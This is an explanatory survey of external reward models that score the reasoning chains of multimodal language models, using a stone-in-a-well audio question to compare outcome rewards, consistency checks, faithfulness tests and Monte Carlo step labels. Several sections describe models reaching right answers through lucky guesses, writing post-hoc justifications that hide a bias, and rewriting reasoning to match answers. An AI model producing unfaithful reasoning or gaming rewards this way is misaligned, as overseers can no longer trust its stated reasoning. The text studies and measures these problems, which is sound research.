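# External reward models that score the reasoning of multimodal language models

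## Why a right answer does not show that the reasoning was sound

A multimodal language model takes images, video or audio as input along with text. Given a question about a photograph or a recording, it usually writes out some reasoning, called a reasoning chain, before its final answer. An external reward model, or judge, is a second model that scores this chain. Developers use the scores to train the first model or to choose among several of its answers. More commonly, they ignore the chain and compare the final answer with a known correct one, which takes less computation. But this comparison also accepts correct answers that rest on bad reasoning.

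### The stone in the well

*The Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an account of a competition for audio models, includes an example in which a model has to estimate the depth of a well from a recording. Someone throws a stone into the well at the moment a person starts speaking, and the splash comes about eight seconds later. The model has to choose from four ranges: 0–100, 100–200, 200–300 and 300–400 m. In its reasoning, it treats the sound as an echo, puts the delay at 2 to 2.5 seconds, and gives the formula "speed of sound times delay, divided by two". It then chooses 200–300 m, which is the correct range.

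The eight seconds cover two journeys. The stone falls for t seconds, and the sound of the splash then climbs back for the remaining 8 − t. Both cover the same depth, so, neglecting air resistance,

½ × 9.8 × t² = 340 × (8 − t)

which gives t ≈ 7.24 s and a depth of about 257 m. The question comes from an earlier benchmark, which Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MMAR*, introduced with a worked answer of about 262 m. The difference is rounding, and both figures fall in the correct range.

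The model did not get 200–300 m from the calculation it wrote down. Its formula gives 340 × 2 / 2 = 340 m for a delay of 2 seconds, which falls in the next range up, and 425 m for 2.5 seconds, which is above the highest range. The two mistakes do not cancel out, and correcting only one of them would not give 200–300 m either. With the correct physics, 2 to 2.5 seconds would mean a well 19 to 29 m deep, and with the correct time, the echo formula would give 1,360 m.

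A right answer may have been a guess, which succeeds one time in four on a question with four options. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) also describes how a model's internal representation of the input can lead straight to an answer through spurious correlations or habits of language, in which case the chain of reasoning is a justification after the fact.

### Four things a judge might check

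A judge could object to the well chain on several grounds, and a chain can fail on one while passing on another.

A chain is consistent if it supports the answer that follows it. Whether this chain passes depends on how closely the judge checks it. The chain contains the sentence "This timing places the depth in the 200–300 meter range", which agrees with the answer. Only a judge that does the multiplication gets 340 to 425 m and finds the mismatch. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) gives a more obvious example, in which LLaVA-v1.6-7B was asked which of three Xbox consoles in an image was smallest. The model correctly picked the middle one, but its chain described that console as larger than the others.

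A judge might instead check whether each step in the chain is correct. The echo formula fails this check. Halving is correct when sound travels both down and back, but in the well the stone makes the downward trip, and it moves far more slowly than sound. Anyone who knows school physics can spot this error without playing the recording.

The stated delay of 2 to 2.5 seconds is a different sort of mistake. It is a perceptual claim, a statement about what the recording contains, and a reader can discover that it is false only by checking the recording, because nothing in the text of the chain shows the error. A chain is grounded when its perceptual claims are true of the image or recording, so this chain is not grounded.

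Finally, a judge can give one score for the quality of the whole chain. The well chain reads fairly smoothly because it names a formula, gives its measurement as a range, mentions reverberation and rules out the other options. The challenge's judge gave it 0.4 out of 1, using a checklist of five criteria written for this question. A judge with no checklist could easily give it a higher score.

In the MMAR paper, Ma and colleagues use the same well to illustrate different kinds of error, and their cases show that a chain of reasoning can have some of these properties without the others. A model that takes the delay to be 6 seconds and does everything else properly arrives at about 150 m, which is in the wrong range. Its chain is consistent and its physics is sound, but its premise is false. A model that gets the 8 seconds right but forgets the sound's return journey arrives at 314 m, which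 is also wrong. Its chain is grounded and consistent, with one bad step. In the third case, the time and the equations are correct, but a slip in the algebra makes the fall last 6.5 seconds, which gives about 206 m. The paper places this result in the 100–200 m range, but 206 m lies in the correct range, so a model that made the slip and then chose the range containing its result would be marked correct.

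The well chain returns in later sections, where each kind of judge has to score it.

### How often it happens

Estimates of how often right answers come with unsound reasoning vary a good deal. Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues (2026) audited 1,629 responses from three audio models in *SEABED*, a benchmark of questions about Southeast Asian speech. Among the correct answers, 75.7% came with reasoning that fitted the recording, 9.2% with reasoning that partly fitted it, and 15.1% with reasoning that was unsupported or contradicted it. The last group, which they call lucky guesses, made up 8.7% of the correct answers from the most accurate model and 26.1% of those from the least accurate. Another language model assigned the labels by comparing each chain of reasoning with a reference transcript and other known facts about the recording, and humans spot-checked only a small number of them. The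 labels also describe only the reasoning the model stated, so a chain that fits the recording does not prove that the sound caused the answer.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports much higher figures for three text-only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Between 50% and 69% of correct answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model. The study counts a reasoning chain as flawed when its score falls below 0.8, and the percentages depend heavily on that threshold. The two sets of numbers measure different faults in different models, so it would be a mistake to average them or to read the gap as a difference between audio and text.

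A reasoning chain can also describe the image faithfully and still end in a wrong answer. Uppaal and colleagues found such chains when they separated statements about the image from inferences based on them. On one image benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model answered only 35% of the questions correctly, although the judge flagged 8.4% of its statements about the images as faulty.

### What training does with a lucky guess

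This matters more when the answers are used in training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces responses. Each response receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. A process reward depends on the reasoning chain, judged step by step or as a whole. In their paper on *AudioRSI*, a method for training audio models, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe outcome rewards as the dominant design in their field, but flawed because a right answer receives the same reward whether it comes from careful acoustic analysis or a lucky guess.

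The training method in most of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text mathematics. Its predecessor, PPO, needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of responses to the same question and uses the group's average as the standard of comparison. If the responses earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

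A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation within the group. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Two safeguards keep the changes small: a cap on how much any single update gains by shifting probabilities, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. With an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage. If the well chain is rewarded, then, training reinforces the wrong delay and the wrong formula along with the right answer.

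Suppose the policy answers the well question four times. The process scores in this table are made up to illustrate the arithmetic, and the second chain's score is lower than the 0.4 in the challenge.

| Response | Outcome reward | Advantage | Process score | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s, full calculation, 257 m; picks 200–300 m | 1 | +1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +1.41 |
| 2–2.5 s, echo formula; picks 200–300 m | 1 | +1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +0.47 |
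| 8 s, sound's return forgotten, 314 m; picks 300–400 m | 0 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.78 |
| 2 s, echo formula, 340 m; picks 300–400 m | 0 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.09 |

When only the outcome is scored, the sound derivation and the lucky guess both get +1. With the process score added, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.64, so training reinforces the derivation three times as strongly as the guess.

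Training still encourages the second response, which is a guess, and discourages the fourth, even though the two reason equally badly and the fourth at least gives the answer its formula leads to. In this example, the guess would score below the group's average only if the process score counted more than two and a half times as much as the answer. At that weight, the judge's mistakes start to have a large effect on training.

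Barrios and Jin object that a plain sum of the two rewards lets a policy get most of its reward by guessing. Their alternative scores steps by matching them to reference steps. It gives an answer bonus plus a step bonus when the answer is right, and only 0.3 times the step bonus when it is wrong. With both bonuses set to 1, the four totals become 1.8, 1.2, 0.12 and 0.06. Decent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer now receives almost no reward, while the correct guess still receives 1.2 because the formula is still a sum for right answers.

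Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise in the judge's scores. If all four answers are right, their outcome rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. If process scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 are added, the best response gets an advantage of +1.41, the same as the sound derivation in the table, even though so small a spread could easily be noise. Fan and colleagues omit the division for simplicity and report no resulting instability. Without it, the best response's advantage would be 0.02.

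*DeepSeekMath* also has a variant of GRPO that uses a separate score for each step. It normalizes the scores of all steps in the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. A low score for the misjudged delay would therefore count against that claim and everything before it, but not against the later steps.

Training a model only on whether its answers are correct does not necessarily fix its reasoning, even as training continues. *CORA* (2026) found that models trained with standard GRPO on image questions kept producing reasoning that failed to support their answers or contradicted them, both during training and after it ended. The models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

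Reward models are also useful outside training. In best-of-N selection, a model produces N responses to a question and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, do this with N = 8 on image questions, using a reward model that scores every step and averages the scores. Researchers usually report the share of selected responses whose final answer is correct. That is a fair measure of usefulness, but like the outcome reward, it doesn't check the reasoning. A reward model that scored the lucky chain in the well example above the sound derivation would do just as well on this measure, because both reach the correct answer.

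### From text mathematics to pictures and sound

The practice of scoring steps comes from work on text-only mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems. Models trained on final answers alone and models that imitated human solutions got the answer wrong about equally often, 23.5% against 22.3%. Among solutions with correct answers, reinforcement learning directly on final answers left reasoning mistakes in at least 12.4%, while the best process-based method left them in 3.8%. The lowest figure, 3.4% against a previous best of 14.0%, came from imitating human solutions and then training against a reward model that had learned only from final answers. To the researchers' surprise, that reward model's scores tracked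 the correctness of steps better than the correctness of answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to the harder MATH dataset and collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Using a reward model trained on step labels to pick the best of N solutions solved 78.2% of a test subset, more than using an outcome-trained reward model or a majority vote. The advantage over outcome training held when they trained smaller models on identical solutions. They also noted that an automatic answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so an outcome-trained reward model learns from mislabeled examples. Their result concerns choosing among answers, because they did not use the reward model to improve the model that wrote the solutions.

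*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) offers a theoretical counterargument. It proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible responses, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from steps, because the extra data needed grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. On this view, any practical advantage of process supervision probably reflects weak algorithms. But the theorem is about how much data it takes to achieve a high reward. If a lucky guess receives full reward, learning to achieve that reward efficiently does not ensure sound reasoning.

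Checking reasoning about images and recordings requires more than the text. A word problem states every premise, so a labeler can verify each step from the problem statement. In the well question, the crucial premise is the delay, which can only be heard in the recording. A text-only judge, which reads the chain but receives neither image nor audio, can catch the echo formula and the bad arithmetic but not the wrong delay. Suppose a model put the delay at 7.5 seconds and did the physics correctly. It would get about 228 m and choose the correct range, and both the answer check and a text-only judge would pass the chain even though its one perceptual claim was false.

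Many of the errors are also in perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks of intuitive visual reasoning. It attributed 53% to misreading what was visible in the image, 41% to wrong inferences about things the image did not show, such as hidden objects or motives, and only 5% to faulty logic. The tasks were chosen to be visual, which raises the share of perceptual errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on a mixed set of text and image questions that people find easy. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The results for audio are more mixed. Ma and colleagues examined 100 failures of one audio model on MMAR and classified 37 as perceptual errors and 20 as reasoning errors. Most of the rest were in a catch-all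 group that included mismatches between the reasoning chain and the answer.

Models can answer some questions about a recording correctly without using the audio. Rajgarhia and colleagues cite earlier work in which models correctly answered 49.8% of the items in MMAU, a popular audio benchmark, with the audio silenced. A right answer on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model used the audio, let alone that it reasoned well about it.

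A perceiving judge, which receives the image or audio as well as the chain, could in principle catch this error by timing the splash itself. But it is also a multimodal language model, and the best of the six models that Rajgarhia and colleagues tested got 50.3% of the Southeast Asian speech questions right. If the judge mistimes the splash in the same way as the policy, it will not mark 2.5 seconds as wrong.

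## Whether the reasoning supports the answer given

A judge that cannot process audio well can still compare a model's reasoning with its answer. This check needs only text, and several training methods base rewards on it, including the audio methods Audio-Thinker and CESAR. The meaning of a pass depends on how the judge compares the two.

### Two ways to be inconsistent

*CORA* makes a yes-or-no judgment of whether a chain supports the answer given. A chain can fail by implying a different answer. In one example, a model is asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. Its chain concludes that the trailer is closer, but the model answers "traffic cone", which is correct. A chain can also fail by giving no real evidence for any answer, for instance by listing the options without choosing one. The inconsistency rate is the share of responses with either fault, among those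 whose chain and answer the judge can extract.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark for text reasoning models, does not count a switch from one answer to another as a fault if the later text identifies the premise or step that was wrong.

Judges often apply a narrower test than the definition suggests. GPT-5 labeled the responses in *CORA* by copying out the chain's final conclusion and the answer, then deciding whether the two meant the same thing. A chain with no conclusion counted as inconsistent. The judge used for measurement in *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) makes a similar comparison and ignores small differences such as a missing unit. Neither procedure requires the judge to check the steps that lead to the conclusion.

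The well chain passes this test because its stated conclusion matches its answer and the judge doesn't do the multiplication. A chain that said only "the depth is 200–300 m" would also pass. A chain that worked out the fall time correctly but stopped before giving a depth would fail, even though it contained nearly everything needed to answer the question.

### Consistency, truth and faithfulness

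A chain can be consistent with its answer and still be false, like the one that timed the splash at 6 seconds. The definition of consistency in *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) allows for this. The paper's consistency judge receives only text and passes a chain that misdescribes the image as long as the answer follows from the description.

Consistency also doesn't show that the chain is faithful, meaning that it produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. In faithful reasoning, the information that determines the answer passes through the chain. In the other route, the model answers directly from the question, but the chain may still contain enough information to determine the same answer. A reader could not tell the two apart from the response alone.

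Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a natural example in text models. When asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. Each response can pass a consistency check on its own, even though the two contradict each other. The researchers suspect that the models are biased towards yes or no and then construct arguments to justify that answer. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% in some production models and was 0.04% in the best model they report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on.

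Testing for faithfulness means intervening in the reasoning. Han and colleagues insert a flawed argument for a different answer into the model's own reasoning and let the model continue. The model counts as faithful on that question only if its original and altered responses are both consistent, and the inserted argument changed either the position its reasoning took or its answer. Across twelve open models and 7,186 text problems, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because they were inconsistent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, instead remove internal concepts shared by the chain and the model's direct answer, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

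A similar test of the well chain would change the stated delay to 1 second, delete the sentence that names the range, and ask for the answer again. The echo formula would then give 170 m. If the model still chose 200–300 m, the calculation probably did not produce its answer.

When an image model's reasoning doesn't match its answer, the mismatch can be a sign of bias. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added misleading cues to questions about which of two objects was closer, such as a hint in the text or a thicker box around one object. Some models that followed the cue wrote a coherent justification for the wrong answer and never mentioned the cue. Others reasoned correctly towards the right answer and then abruptly switched to the wrong one. A consistency check detects only the abrupt switch, which was also less common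 when the cue was in the image. A model rewarded for agreement between its reasoning and its answer could learn to write the coherent justification instead, which would hide the bias without removing it, though the study did not test this.

### Answer-only training can make it worse

The measurements in *CORA* come from four Qwen vision-language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on mathematics with diagrams, visual puzzles, and spatial questions about images, using standard GRPO with rewards only for correct answers and correct formatting. They then had early, middle and late versions of each model answer the training questions again. This produced about 719,000 usable responses, which GPT-5 labeled.

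Inconsistency between the reasoning and the answer appeared in every model and task. It was less common on the spatial questions, where a model can often read the answer off the image, and more common on mathematics and puzzles. It often increased during training. When the two disagreed, the answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning.

Other groups found the same trend. Kancheti and colleagues found that 1,000 steps of GRPO raised accuracy on spatial questions from 57.7% to 65.1%, but also raised inconsistency from 7.4% to 26.1%. Jia and colleagues saw inconsistency rise from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. They also found that the share of responses that were both right and consistent peaked at 51.2% early in training, then fell to 47.4% while ordinary accuracy kept rising. The levels of inconsistency are not comparable across studies because the judges, tasks and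 rules for missing conclusions differ.

### A small classifier as the judge

Calling a large model to judge every response during training is slow and expensive, so *CORA* uses a classifier built on ModernBERT, a compact text encoder. The classifier treats consistency as natural language inference, judging whether a premise (the question and reasoning) implies a hypothesis ("The final answer is", followed by the answer). The researchers drew about 90,000 pairs from the labeled responses and used 80% of them for training and the rest for testing. The classifier stays fixed while the policy trains, and its estimated probability that the response is consistent serves as the reward.

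On the test pairs, the classifier agreed with GPT-5's labels 87.3% of the time. Agreement was highest on puzzles, at 97.3%, and lowest on mathematics, at 81.0%, where the classifier accepted about a quarter of the inconsistent chains as consistent. Its training labels were based on comparing stated conclusions, so training did little to reward checking a calculation like the one in the well chain.

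Adding this reward to the answer reward can make training strongly penalize a correct answer. Suppose all four responses in a group are right and the classifier scores them 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If GRPO normalizes the sums, the identical answer rewards cancel out. The first three responses get an advantage of +0.58 and the last gets −1.73, even though its answer is also correct. This problem becomes more common late in training, when most responses in a group are right or most are wrong.

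The study's remedy is to normalize the two rewards separately and then add them:

A_i = α × (t_i − mean(t)) / std(t) + β × (c_i − mean(c)) / std(c)

Here t is the task reward for correctness and format, c is the consistency reward, and α and β set their relative weights. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, α was 1, and β was 0.5 for mathematics and puzzles and 0.05 for spatial questions. In the example, the last response would get −0.87 with β at 0.5 and −0.09 with β at 0.05. Dividing by std(c) can still magnify noise, and only a low β limits the effect.

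The study also multiplies the consistency reward by a second weight, which shrinks during training on some datasets. As the formula is written, the shrinking has almost no effect, because the weight scales the numerator and the standard deviation equally. The weight matters only when it falls below 0.05, which switches the consistency reward off. On the spatial questions, the weight started at 0.3 and halved every 40 steps, so the consistency reward was active for only about 100 steps.

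The researchers compared each model with a version trained by standard GRPO. Inconsistency fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy rose in 15. This selection includes large gains and some of the failures.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, GRPO → with consistency reward (%) | Inconsistency, GRPO → with consistency reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PuzzleVQA | 76.10 → 76.60 | 16.29 → 3.37 |
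| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVision | 12.99 → 17.00 | 15.80 → 8.28 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | PuzzleVQA | 77.00 → 81.95 | 30.21 → 5.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MathVista | 59.40 → 61.30 | 10.05 → 15.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | PuzzleVQA | 65.45 → 64.35 | 32.71 → 24.06 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | MathVision | 15.36 → 11.71 | 46.96 → 54.78 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | PuzzleVQA | 51.10 → 63.35 | 100 → 99.90 |

Results were best for the two 7-billion-parameter models, whose inconsistency fell on every benchmark. The smallest model got worse on MathVision in both respects. According to the paper, small models may write incomplete or empty reasoning, which leaves little for a consistency reward to score. The last row fits this explanation, since almost none of that model's chains supported an answer before or after. Yet its accuracy rose by 12 points, which better agreement cannot explain. The table also has exceptions in both directions to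 the paper's claim that lower inconsistency goes with higher accuracy.

The MathVision figures also call for caution, because a separate breakdown of the Qwen2.5-VL-7B responses implies inconsistency rates of 60.7% before and 30.8% after, far above those in the table. The two counts might differ in how they treat responses with no extractable conclusion. Inconsistency falls by about half in both.

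### Shuffling the options

In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduce ACRE, which tests whether a model's reasoning supports its answer to a multiple-choice question without having a judge read the reasoning. The model writes its reasoning and an answer. The researchers then shuffle the options, give the model the same image or video and the same reasoning, and ask only for a new answer. If the reasoning supports an option's content, the model should choose that option again wherever it now appears. Reasoning that ends with "thus the answer is (C)" may lead the model to choose whatever is now labeled C.

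On MMVU, a video benchmark, a model trained to imitate written reasoning kept the same answer after shuffling in 31.4% of cases. Further training with GRPO raised this to 49.8%, and ACRE raised it to 74.6%. But GRPO lowered the score on a different test, of whether the original chains agreed with their answers, from 82.3% to 79.7% as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

ACRE uses the shuffling test to assign a bonus. The last column of the table is based on a reward of 1 for a right first answer and excludes the rewards for format and length.

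| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

Trained on the same 9,200 questions, ACRE beat GRPO by an average of 2.2 points across three video benchmarks (63.7% against 61.5%) and 1.5 points across two mathematics benchmarks (59.8% against 58.3%). Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. In GPT-4o-mini's evaluation, chains and answers agreed more often with ACRE (82.8% on MMVU and 87.5% on MathVista) than with GRPO (79.7% and 81.3%). Human experts who checked 50 responses from each benchmark also found improvements. In a comparison on a smaller training set, the extra pass raised training time only from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU-hours, because the model generates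 a new answer but not a new chain.

It is less clear that agreement caused the gain. A model that gets the question right and then changes its answer loses only 0.1 in reward. When the researchers removed that difference by setting the middle bonus to 1, accuracy on MMVU was still 64.5%, so more than three quarters of the gain remained. The bonus in the third row of the table may matter more. It is given for reasoning that lets the model recover the right option after first choosing the wrong one.

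The model also sees the image or video again when it gives its second answer, so it can ignore the chain and answer from what it sees both times. Agreement between the two answers then shows that its perception is stable but reveals little about the reasoning. The well chain would probably also pass, since it names the range in words rather than by letter.

### Whether agreement costs accuracy

A model can make an inconsistent response consistent by changing the reasoning to fit the answer or the answer to fit the reasoning. If the answer is right more often than the reasoning, as *CORA* found, changing the answer lowers accuracy. After standard GRPO, 12.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses on PuzzleVQA were right but inconsistent, and 3.6% were wrong and inconsistent. If the model had always changed its answers to fit its reasoning, the 12.9% would have become wrong and at most 3.6% would have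 become right.

With the consistency reward, correct answers supported by the reasoning rose from 62.6% to 73.6% of responses, while correct answers not supported by it fell to 2.9%. Wrong answers supported by the reasoning rose by only 1.7 points. The reasoning apparently changed to fit the answers, which protects accuracy, but it is unclear whether the model now reasons its way to an answer or writes reasoning to match an answer it would have given anyway.

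The traffic cone example shows how hard it is to tell whether a chain of reasoning supports its answer. Before the consistency training, the model treated the cone's smaller size as a sign that it was farther away. Afterwards, the model still described the cone as smaller, but wrote that its "size and position" suggested it was closer. The new chain agrees with the answer, but it reaches the opposite conclusion from the same observation about size.

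Other versions of the training did lose accuracy. When the researchers added the two rewards before normalizing, inconsistency on CVBench, the spatial benchmark, fell to 1.2%, but accuracy was 76.1%, below the 77.8% of standard GRPO. It was also below standard GRPO on both puzzle benchmarks. This version removed both the separate normalization and the weight β, so the comparison does not show which had protected accuracy. Replacing the classifier with GPT-4o-mini lowered inconsistency on CVBench to about 6%, less than with the classifier, but accuracy dropped to 75.3%. More responses were consistent but wrong, 22.1% against 19.0% with the classifier.

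Sometimes the reasoning is more reliable than the answer. Huang and colleagues examined another model, Video-R1-7B, on MMVU and found correct reasoning with a wrong answer in 18.4% of samples, but wrong reasoning with a correct answer in only 2.5%. Changing the answers to match the reasoning would improve accuracy in this case. So whether making the two agree reduces accuracy depends on the model, the task, and whether training changes the reasoning or the answer.

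One precaution, used by Kancheti and colleagues, is to reward consistency only when the answer is right, so that a model gains nothing from reasoning that supports a wrong answer. When they added this reward and one for drawing boxes around the right objects to the answer reward, inconsistency fell from 26.1% to 4.2% and accuracy slipped from 65.2% to 65.0%. With a consistency reward alone, normalized separately and given more weight whenever consistency fell short of a target, inconsistency was 0.5% and accuracy rose to 66.2%. The evaluation used a different judge model than training did, so the improvement does not just reflect the training judge's biases.

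*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) also restricts the bonus to right answers, in this case to questions about video. A slowly updated copy of the policy estimates how probable the answer is, given the question and the chain. The chain earns the bonus if that probability is close to or above the group's average. Consistency rose from 57.9% with standard GRPO to 82.4%, and accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. Much of this gain came from dropping the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which alone raised consistency to 70.0% and accuracy to 51.3%. Another version had the copy generate a new answer from the chain and rewarded the chain if that answer was right. It had the highest consistency, 86.4%, but only 49.4% accuracy on the hardest questions.

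Restricting the bonus to right answers does nothing about the well chain, whose answer is right.

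## Whether each step is correct

The echo formula in the well chain is wrong no matter which answer follows it, and catching the error requires checking the steps one by one. A process reward model (PRM) does this by reading a question and a chain of reasoning and scoring each step. To train one, researchers need many steps labeled right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues used human labels, but image PRMs usually learn from automatic ones, which are based on how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step.

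### Labeling a step by what follows it

Wang and colleagues trained VisualPRM, a judge with 8 billion parameters, on a dataset called VisualPRM400K. The dataset contains about 400,000 step-by-step solutions to questions about images, with roughly 2 million steps in total. InternVL2.5 models, a family of open multimodal models, wrote four solutions to each question, and the researchers split each solution into at most 12 steps. They then had a model start from the end of each step and write 16 separate continuations, each ending in an answer. The share of continuations that reach the known correct answer is the step's Monte Carlo score, named after the practice of estimating a quantity by random sampling:

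mc_i = (correct continuations from step i) / (all continuations from step i)

A step counts as correct if mc_i > 0, meaning that at least one of the 16 continuations from that step reaches the known answer. About 10% of the steps fail this test. The method needs no human labels, only questions with known answers, but it requires about 32 million continuations, 16 for each of 2 million steps.

VisualPRM learns to predict these labels. It receives the image, the question and the steps up to step i, and predicts "+" for a correct step or "−" for an incorrect one. Its score for the step is the probability of "+", and its score for a solution with n steps is the average:

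s_i = P("+" | image, question, steps 1 to i)

S = (s_1 + … + s_n) / n

The judge scores all the steps in one pass, without writing an explanation. This is much faster than generating a verdict on each step.

One published training example asks which date is mentioned in a scanned letter, which contains the date "11/20". The first two columns of the table come from the paper, the third shows the labels under the paper's rule, and the fourth shows them under a stricter threshold.

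| Step | Correct continuations (of 16) | Label if mc > 0 | Label if mc > 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a plan for finding the date | 1 | correct | incorrect |
| Proposes to look for a date in the text | 3 | correct | incorrect |
| "Steps broken down:" | 2 | correct | incorrect |
| Finds "11/20" and reads it as November 20 | 9 | correct | correct |
| "Final answer: 11/20" | 0 | incorrect | incorrect |

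The last row looks odd because "11/20" does appear in the letter. Nine continuations from the previous step succeeded, and that step also gives the date as November 20, so the answer checker probably expected a different format. The third row is only a heading, but it has a label like any other step.

Wang and colleagues also tried labeling each step by whether it raised or lowered the Monte Carlo score. This would make the heading in the third row a bad step, because three continuations succeeded before it and two after it. A difference of one success could easily arise by chance. With 16 continuations before the step, 16 after it, and a true success rate of one half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18, or nearly three successes. Judges trained on these labels selected worse answers, which the researchers attribute to noise.

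### Right answers from wrong steps

The labels rest on a premise: a good step is one from which the model can still reach the right answer. On a multiple-choice question, a model can reach it by guessing. With four options, a single guess fails three times in four, so the chance that at least one of 16 guesses succeeds is

1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 0.99

A step that destroys all useful information would therefore pass 99% of the time. Raising the threshold lowers this figure, but Wang and colleagues found that doing so did not improve the judge. The second column of the next table is calculated for pure guessing among four options. The third is the accuracy they measured when each judge chose among eight solutions by InternVL2.5-8B.

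| A step passes if | Chance that it passes by guessing | Accuracy with the resulting judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mc > 0 | 99% | 41.1 |
| mc > 0.0625 | 94% | 40.4 |
| mc > 0.125 | 80% | 40.5 |
| mc > 0.25 | 37% | 40.0 |

(The paper prints the second threshold as 0.625, which is probably a misprint, since the thresholds are in increasing order.) The accuracies differ by only about a point, so they are weak evidence for the lenient rule. The letter example suggests why a strict rule might not help. The question was hard for the model, or at least for the answer checker, so even harmless opening remarks led to few successes. A threshold of 0.25 would label all three remarks incorrect.

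Free-form questions are harder to answer correctly by guessing, but the lenient rule can still pass bad steps and fail good ones. If the model has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer after a bad step, at least one of 16 continuations will succeed 56% of the time, and the step will pass. If a question is so hard that the model has the same 5% chance even after a correct step, that step will fail 44% of the time.

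A wrong step can be labeled correct if the model continuing from it corrects the mistake, just as it can if the model guesses the right answer. If the model corrects the mistake in one continuation out of ten, the chance that at least one of 16 continuations does so is about 81%, and one is enough for the step to be labeled correct. Better models correct mistakes more often, so using a stronger model to generate the continuations can make the labels miss more errors.

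The same procedure would probably mark every step of the well chain as correct. The last sentence names the range 200–300 m, so almost every continuation from it would give that answer. If the continuations started from the false delay or the echo formula, a model that guessed among the four ranges would almost certainly pick the right one at least once. But a model that followed its own formula would get 340 to 425 m every time and never choose 200–300 m, which would expose the error. The labels are therefore more informative when the model that writes the continuations acts on its own reasoning, which models often fail to do, as the previous section showed.

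Monte Carlo labeling can also mark a correct step wrong. In an example from VisualProcessBench, a set of steps labeled by hand, a model has to arrange the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 into two numbers with the largest possible sum. It chooses 54 and 32, which add up to 86, although 53 + 42 would give 95. The annotators marked the choice of numbers wrong and the addition right. Monte Carlo labeling would probably mark the addition wrong too, because few continuations from "54 + 32 = 86" would end in 95. Since the score depends on the whole solution up to that point, one early mistake can lower the score of every correct step after it.

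### Labels from a stronger model

An alternative is to ask a more capable model whether each step is correct. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on about 290,000 solutions written by GPT-4.1. The team ran 16 continuations from each step, as Wang and colleagues did, and also had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, examine the image and look for errors in the steps. Judges trained on o4-mini's labels selected better answers than judges trained on Monte Carlo labels, whether the Monte Carlo threshold was 0, 0.5 or 0.9.

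The two methods agreed on only about 20% of the incorrect samples. At least one of them must often be wrong about where the errors are, and the better selection results suggest that the Monte Carlo labels are wrong more often. But o4-mini's labels also have weaknesses. o4-mini found an error in 99% of the solutions to RAVEN, a set of visual pattern puzzles that made up about two thirds of the data, compared with 18% to 40% for the other five sources. GPT-4.1 may have been that bad at the puzzles, or o4-mini may have misread many of them.

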